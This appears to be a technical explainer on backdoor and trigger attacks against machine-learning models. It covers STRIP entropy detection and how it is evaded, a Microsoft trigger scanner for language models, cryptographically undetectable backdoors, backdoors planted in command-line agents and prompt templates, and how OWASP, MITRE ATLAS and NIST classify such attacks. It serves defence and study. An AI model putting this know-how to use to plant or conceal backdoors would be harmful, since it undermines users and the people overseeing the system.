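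*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the opposite warning sign, an answer that stays the same when it should change. The defender blends the incoming picture with many others, one at a time, and runs the model on every blend. In one demonstration, blending a clean handwritten 8 with other digits produced varied answers. When the 8 carried the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target.

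STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many classes and low when it strongly favours one. For $N$ blends and $M$ classes, the score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$. With ten classes, the score can range from 0 to $\log_2 10$, about 3.32 bits.

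Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three classes for a blend of a clean picture. The entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. For a blend of a picture with the trigger, it assigns 0.99 to the target class and divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the other nine. The entropy is then 0.014 + 0.098 = 0.112 bits. If the other blends of each picture give similar results, each picture's average entropy will be close to the value calculated here.

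The defender can set the alarm threshold using only clean pictures. In one CIFAR-10 test by Gao and colleagues, clean inputs had a mean score of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and a threshold of 0.28 rejected about 1 percent of them. That threshold would flag the triggered picture in the example above and pass the clean one.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not how much its answers differ between blends. If a model confidently read one blend as a 5 and the next as a 3, the score would be low even for a clean picture. Strong blending usually makes a model unsure, but this is worth checking before relying on the method.

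At a threshold meant to reject 1 percent of clean inputs, STRIP missed 1.85 percent of digits with the square trigger and none of the triggered inputs in four other test cases. Each case used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered pictures. On a traffic-sign model, checking ten blends added 6.1 milliseconds to the original processing time of 4.6 milliseconds. The false alarms may matter more than the delay, because a system that processes 100,000 clean pictures a day would reject about 1,000 of them.

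STRIP is much weaker when a trigger works only on certain kinds of object. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger meant to work on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It succeeded on 98.2 percent of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7 percent of ships and 12.4 percent of trucks. They concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers unless the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. The white cross could be such a trigger if the model responds to it only on a house.

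An attacker who prepares for STRIP can also defeat it. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a modified attack made the entropy of clean and triggered inputs nearly identical. The modification lowered clean accuracy only from 99.12 to 97.36 percent and the attack success rate only from 99.97 to 95.16 percent.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends STRIP beyond images. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, since most replacements leave the trigger in place. The entropy sum still needs a fixed set of classes, so it can't be applied directly to a language model that writes free text.

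OWASP lists STRIP under #TRAIN DATA DISTORTION, even though it describes STRIP as working during inference. The parent control "can only be applied during training", so a company with a finished model could reasonably skip the section and miss STRIP, which needs only clean samples and the model's output probabilities.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has no procedure for finding planted triggers. It recommends validating a model's performance on inputs that represent its intended use, but this kind of test misses a trigger such as a white cross. The evasion test comes closer, because a tester with access to the weights searches for localised changes that mislead the model, with a loose limit on their strength or none at all. The tester may also try guesses, such as whether the model mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign. Such a search could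 find a planted trigger, but it would also find natural weaknesses, and the procedure doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

The same page reviews ten open-source testing tools as of September 2024. It marks three as covering development-time model poisoning and none as covering training data poisoning. This understates the coverage of at least the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which implements activation clustering, spectral signatures and STRIP.

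*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner for language models. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then tests the fragments for signs of a trigger in the model's output probabilities and in its attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token influences others. The scanner recovered working triggers from a range of models, and the user doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour. It needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces much the same response, so a clean scan is useful evidence but doesn't prove that a model is safe.

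Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical scanner can find. One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that prove who sent a message. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which its output differs from the clean version's, unless they can forge a signature. Another construction stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks and assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

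In both constructions the attacker trains the model, so the proofs apply to a dishonest supplier but not to an outsider who slips a few examples into someone else's dataset. The proofs also cover only detection, and a defender might still disable a backdoor without finding it.

### Limiting what a triggered model can do

Restricting a model's actions, which the OWASP AI Exchange calls #LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE, works even if nobody has found the trigger. In an example from the Exchange's *General controls*, a model that summarises a user's emails gets read-only access, so it can't send spam if it is manipulated. The control would also help against the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents, since an agent without access to outside networks can't download the attacker's program. The restriction has to be enforced outside the model, because a backdoor can override an instruction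 in the prompt.

The OWASP AI Exchange also suggests reducing an agent's permissions automatically when untrusted content enters its work. That could stop an attack triggered by a rare string hidden in a web page. It wouldn't stop one triggered by the file path, because the path arrives with a trusted employee's request. Permissions also can't prevent harm through actions the agent needs for its job, such as writing code, which a coding agent could make insecure.

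#OVERSIGHT adds automatic checks or human approval. People tire of approving requests when nearly all of them are harmless, and a backdoored agent behaves normally until the trigger appears, so this is a serious weakness. Approval is more useful for a few costly actions, such as large payments, than for everything an agent does. For a classifier, an independent source can serve as the check: a car that reads "speed limit" where its map shows a stop sign can slow down.

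### Who trained the model?

OWASP asks "Who trains/finetunes the model?" during risk analysis, and the answer determines which of these controls a company can use. A company that trains its own model can use all of them. It can protect and filter its data, train several models, and keep a trusted test set away from the people who supply the training data. A company that only fine-tunes a downloaded model controls only the last part of training, and the model may already contain a backdoor.

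A company that runs downloaded weights can't inspect the original training data, but it can prune, retrain or scan the model, use STRIP where the task allows, and verify a cryptographic signature on the model file. A valid signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but the supplier's training data may still have been poisoned. OWASP is inconsistent about whether the company can use #MODEL ENSEMBLE. The text on supplied models includes it among the remaining options, while the list below that text leaves it to the supplier. The company can't split training data it doesn't have, but it could compare models from independent suppliers.

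A customer who rents a hosted model has neither the data nor the weights, so they can't use pruning, retraining against a backdoor or Microsoft's scanner. They can use STRIP only for a classification task and only if the provider returns probabilities, and it requires many extra queries per input. OWASP advises customers to ask for assurance that the provider prevents poisoning, but admits that providers are typically not very open about their countermeasures. The customer still controls which inputs reach the model, what is logged and which actions the model's output can cause. For most companies that rent a model, tightly limiting those actions is the most dependable protection, because it doesn't rely on the provider's assurances or on recognising the trigger.

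## How do MITRE ATLAS and NIST classify the same attack?

ATLAS, a project of the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It divides an attack with a planted trigger into a chain of techniques, each with its own entry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that puts the whole attack in one class, backdoor poisoning, even though the attacker presents the trigger to a finished model.

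MITRE groups techniques by tactic, which is the attacker's aim at that point, such as getting into a system or keeping a foothold there. An analyst can then describe an incident as a sequence of techniques. NIST's scheme, set out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), first separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI. It then sorts attacks by the stage of learning, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. The main goals are to make a system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or to extract private information.

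NIST added an index of attacks to the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, with an identifier for each class. As of March 2026, NIST had announced no replacement on the report's web page, but it had warned there of an error on page x, which is part of the index. Identifiers copied from the index are therefore worth checking against the main text.

The three schemes classify OWASP's example of the missile and the white crosses as follows. The ATLAS names come from the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026).

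| Step | OWASP AI Exchange | MITRE ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker adds pictures of houses with crosses, labelled as planes | Data poisoning | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), using control of training data |
| The model learns the backdoor | Data poisoning | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Backdoor poisoning |
| The attacker paints a cross on a door | Evasion after data poisoning (2.1.5) | Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Backdoor poisoning, using control of test data |
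| The model classifies the house as a plane | Evasion after data poisoning (2.1.5) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Integrity violation |

### The chain in ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS lists Insert Backdoor Trigger under a broader technique called Craft Adversarial Data. The other four sub-techniques are white-box optimization, black-box optimization, black-box transfer and manual modification, which are all ways of finding a weakness in a finished model. MITRE therefore groups the planted trigger with ways of exploiting natural weaknesses, much as OWASP does.

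The first two techniques in the chain overlap. Poison AI Model covers training on poisoned data, direct changes to the weights, and malicious fine-tuning. Only Training Data Poisoning applies to a poisoned dataset that nobody has trained on yet, while a supplier's manual edits to the weights count only as Poison AI Model.

Poison AI Model is a sub-technique of Manipulate AI Model, which MITRE used to call "Backdoor ML Model". The new name covers more. An earlier version of MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* entry includes changes to a model's architecture and malware that runs when someone loads the model file. A model file containing malware may classify every picture correctly and need no trigger, so "backdoor" in the machine-learning sense no longer fitted. That version also left out behaviour that appears only for certain inputs, but MITRE restored it in July 2026 with a sentence about models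 that behave as expected until selected inputs or conditions occur.

Training Data Poisoning changed in the opposite direction. The older version, MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, describes an input with an Insert Backdoor Trigger that later activates the planted weakness. That description fits backdoors well, but not poisoning that only makes a model less accurate. The July 2026 text is more accurate because it treats backdoors as one of several possible results. However, it no longer mentions Insert Backdoor Trigger, so it doesn't direct readers from the poisoned data to the technique for activating the backdoor.

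### How much of the chain has happened?

Splitting the attack lets MITRE rate the evidence for each step. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning as Realized, and both Poison AI Model and Insert Backdoor Trigger as Demonstrated.

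The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe fit this pattern. Users corrupted Microsoft's Tay chatbot within a day of its release in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted altered samples of a ransomware family so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and none of these accounts involves a planted trigger. A risk assessment that cites the "Realized" rating as evidence of real backdoor attacks would overstate what MITRE has recorded.

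PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, a third-party copy of an ATLAS case study, shows why the middle step also needs care. Researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model to return a false fact, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The poisoned model convincingly demonstrated the supply-chain risk, but it was not clearly backdoored, since the summary describes no trigger.

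MITRE's chain also has a gap for language models. The entries for poisoning data and models apply to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but Insert Backdoor Trigger applies only to predictive AI. The made-up tag that Souly and colleagues used to make a language model produce gibberish therefore has no exact match at the second stage. "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered", a technique MITRE added in September 2025, isn't an exact match either, because a planted trigger can be a meaningless string with no instructions in it.

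Several ATLAS mitigations apply to the attack. Sanitize Training Data and Maintain AI Dataset Provenance cover the data, and Verify AI Artifacts checks whether anyone has modified a file. Validate AI Model includes testing for backdoor triggers, though its description gives no method for finding an unknown trigger. Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection covers screening inputs to deployed classifiers. MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, which matches OWASP's reason for excluding #RATE LIMIT.

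In May 2026, PromptRiskDB listed six mitigations for the data-poisoning technique. One was an AI bill of materials, a list of everything that went into building a model. Another was to limit the release of datasets and models, because attackers can target published datasets. This may protect a company's own data, but it doesn't help a company that trains on data published by others.

### Evasion, targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning

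Three of NIST's attack classes are relevant. In evasion (section 2.2), the attacker modifies an input so that a deployed model misclassifies it. Targeted poisoning (2.3.2) corrupts training so that the model gets a few chosen inputs wrong. Backdoor poisoning (2.3.3) makes the model misclassify inputs that contain a trigger.

With the model $f_\theta$, target label $t$ and trigger operation $T$ as before, targeted poisoning aims for

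$$f_\theta(x^*) = t$$

for one particular input $x^*$, or a few of them. Backdoor poisoning aims for

$$f_\theta(T(x)) = t$$

for almost any $x$. An attacker who uses targeted poisoning has to choose the house before training, but never needs to go near it. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose the house years later, but someone has to paint the door.

Vassilev and colleagues make the same point in terms of the attacker's capabilities, writing that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. "Test data" here includes the inputs a deployed model receives. NIST thus recognises the second stage as necessary to the attack but still classes the whole attack as poisoning, which it defines as an attack during training.

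OWASP's decision to call the second stage evasion fits NIST's definitions, although NIST classifies it differently. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that makes a model misbehave at deployment, and a house with a freshly painted cross meets that definition. NIST's section on evasion also mentions trigger objects that look innocuous to people but cause a misclassification.

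Subpopulation poisoning falls between targeted and backdoor poisoning, though NIST places it under targeted poisoning. It makes the model fail on a whole group of inputs that share certain features. Suppose all the houses in one village already have white crosses on their doors. An attacker who poisons the model to fail on houses with white crosses, and leaves the doors alone, has carried out subpopulation poisoning. If the attacker paints a cross on a house elsewhere, the same model has a backdoor. The training data and weights could be identical in both cases, so an engineer examining only the model could not tell which class applies.

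NIST's countermeasures and their limits also differ by class.

| Class | Main mitigations | Limits that NIST gives |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial training; randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely answer under added noise; formal verification | Lower accuracy and extra computation; verification scales poorly |
| Targeted poisoning | Access controls, data cleaning, provenance checks, differential privacy (which limits the influence of each training example) | Differential privacy can lower accuracy; an impossibility result applies to subpopulation attacks |
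| Backdoor poisoning | Data cleaning, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and repair, certified defences | Cleaning is weaker against stealthy poisoning; reconstruction generally assumes a fixed trigger; one inspection method requires training thousands of models |

Most of the backdoor defences were built for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Severi and colleagues in which spectral signatures and activation clustering, two of the data-cleaning methods OWASP lists, failed against correctly labelled poison in malware classifiers. They also cite Khaddaj and colleagues, who found that without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature in the data. This matters for OWASP's entry because the data alone can't always show whether a weakness is natural or planted. Khaddaj and colleagues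 could identify poisoned examples once they assumed that the backdoor was the strongest feature in the data.

For generative AI, NIST recommends checking downloaded training data against cryptographic hashes, but warns that poisoned samples may be very hard to find in a large collection. It also advises designers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit what its outputs can do. This advice is close to OWASP's #LEAST MODEL PRIVILEGE and applies to any class of poisoning.

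### "Targeted", "Trojan" and "backdoor"

OWASP uses "targeted data poisoning", "Trojan attack" and "Backdoor" as synonyms, and links its data-poisoning entry to NIST's section on targeted poisoning. The link is understandable, because OWASP's definition of targeted poisoning covers both of NIST's classes, but the white-cross attack belongs in NIST's next section, on backdoor poisoning. A reader who follows the link will find advice on access controls and differential privacy, and may miss trigger reconstruction and model inspection. OWASP could fix this by linking to both sections.

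"Trojan" isn't a synonym for data poisoning either. The TrojAI documentation uses the term for a model that appears to behave correctly unless a specific trigger is present, however the attacker produced it. It therefore includes backdoors planted by directly altering the weights, but excludes poisoning that makes a model generally ineffective.

NIST also uses its terms inconsistently. Its glossary defines a Trojan as a malicious modification to a model, but says the word may be used interchangeably with "backdoor pattern", which NIST defines as a change to the input (the trigger). OWASP's phrase "called backdoors or triggers" confuses the model with the input in the same way.

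In the section on generative AI (3.2.1), Vassilev and colleagues give as an example of targeted poisoning a model that produces degenerate output when a query contains a trigger word or phrase, which is a backdoor by their own glossary's definition. Souly and colleagues tested almost exactly this case in their gibberish experiment and called the planted behaviour "denial of service". But NIST's index for generative AI lists backdoor poisoning under integrity and privacy, not availability, so two careful analysts could classify the experiment differently and both cite NIST.

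### What the filing changes for a defender

OWASP lists the trigger under input threats, where people who run a deployed model will look. But a team that handles only input threats may never read about the poisoning, which is in another part of the catalogue.

ATLAS is most useful after an incident, because an analyst can record only the steps the evidence supports. It also classifies backdoors by where they are. An attacker can add a second network to a model's architecture, or hide instructions in the template that turns a user's request into the model's full prompt. MITRE added an entry for the template method in July 2026. That method leaves the weights unchanged, so scanning them wouldn't find the backdoor and retraining wouldn't remove it. Because ATLAS lists each step separately, an analyst who sees only a misread sign may record Evade AI Model and never ask about the training data.

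NIST covers the whole attack and its mitigations together. Its list of capabilities suggests two places to stop an attacker, since the standard attack requires influence over both the training data and the inputs. But because NIST lists the attack under training-time attacks, a team that runs a finished model could easily skip it. NIST's section on backdoors in predictive AI also includes no method, such as STRIP, for spotting triggered inputs to a deployed classifier.

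The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in command-line agents fits poorly into all three schemes because the victim's own request triggers it. MITRE describes an adversary who adds the trigger, NIST requires the attacker to control test data, and OWASP defines evasion as crafting an input. A company that correctly followed these definitions could wrongly dismiss the threat because no outsider can reach its agent's inputs.

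In 2026 the Exchange's contributors have been working on a mapping to NIST, ATLAS and the publications of ETSI, a European standards body. OpenCRE, an open-source OWASP tool that links related passages in different security standards, connects the material. Entry 2.1.5 needs links to NIST's section 2.3.3 and to at least the three ATLAS techniques for the data, the model and the trigger. A link to NIST's section on evasion would lead to defences against natural weaknesses, and a link to Insert Backdoor Trigger alone would leave out the poisoned data.
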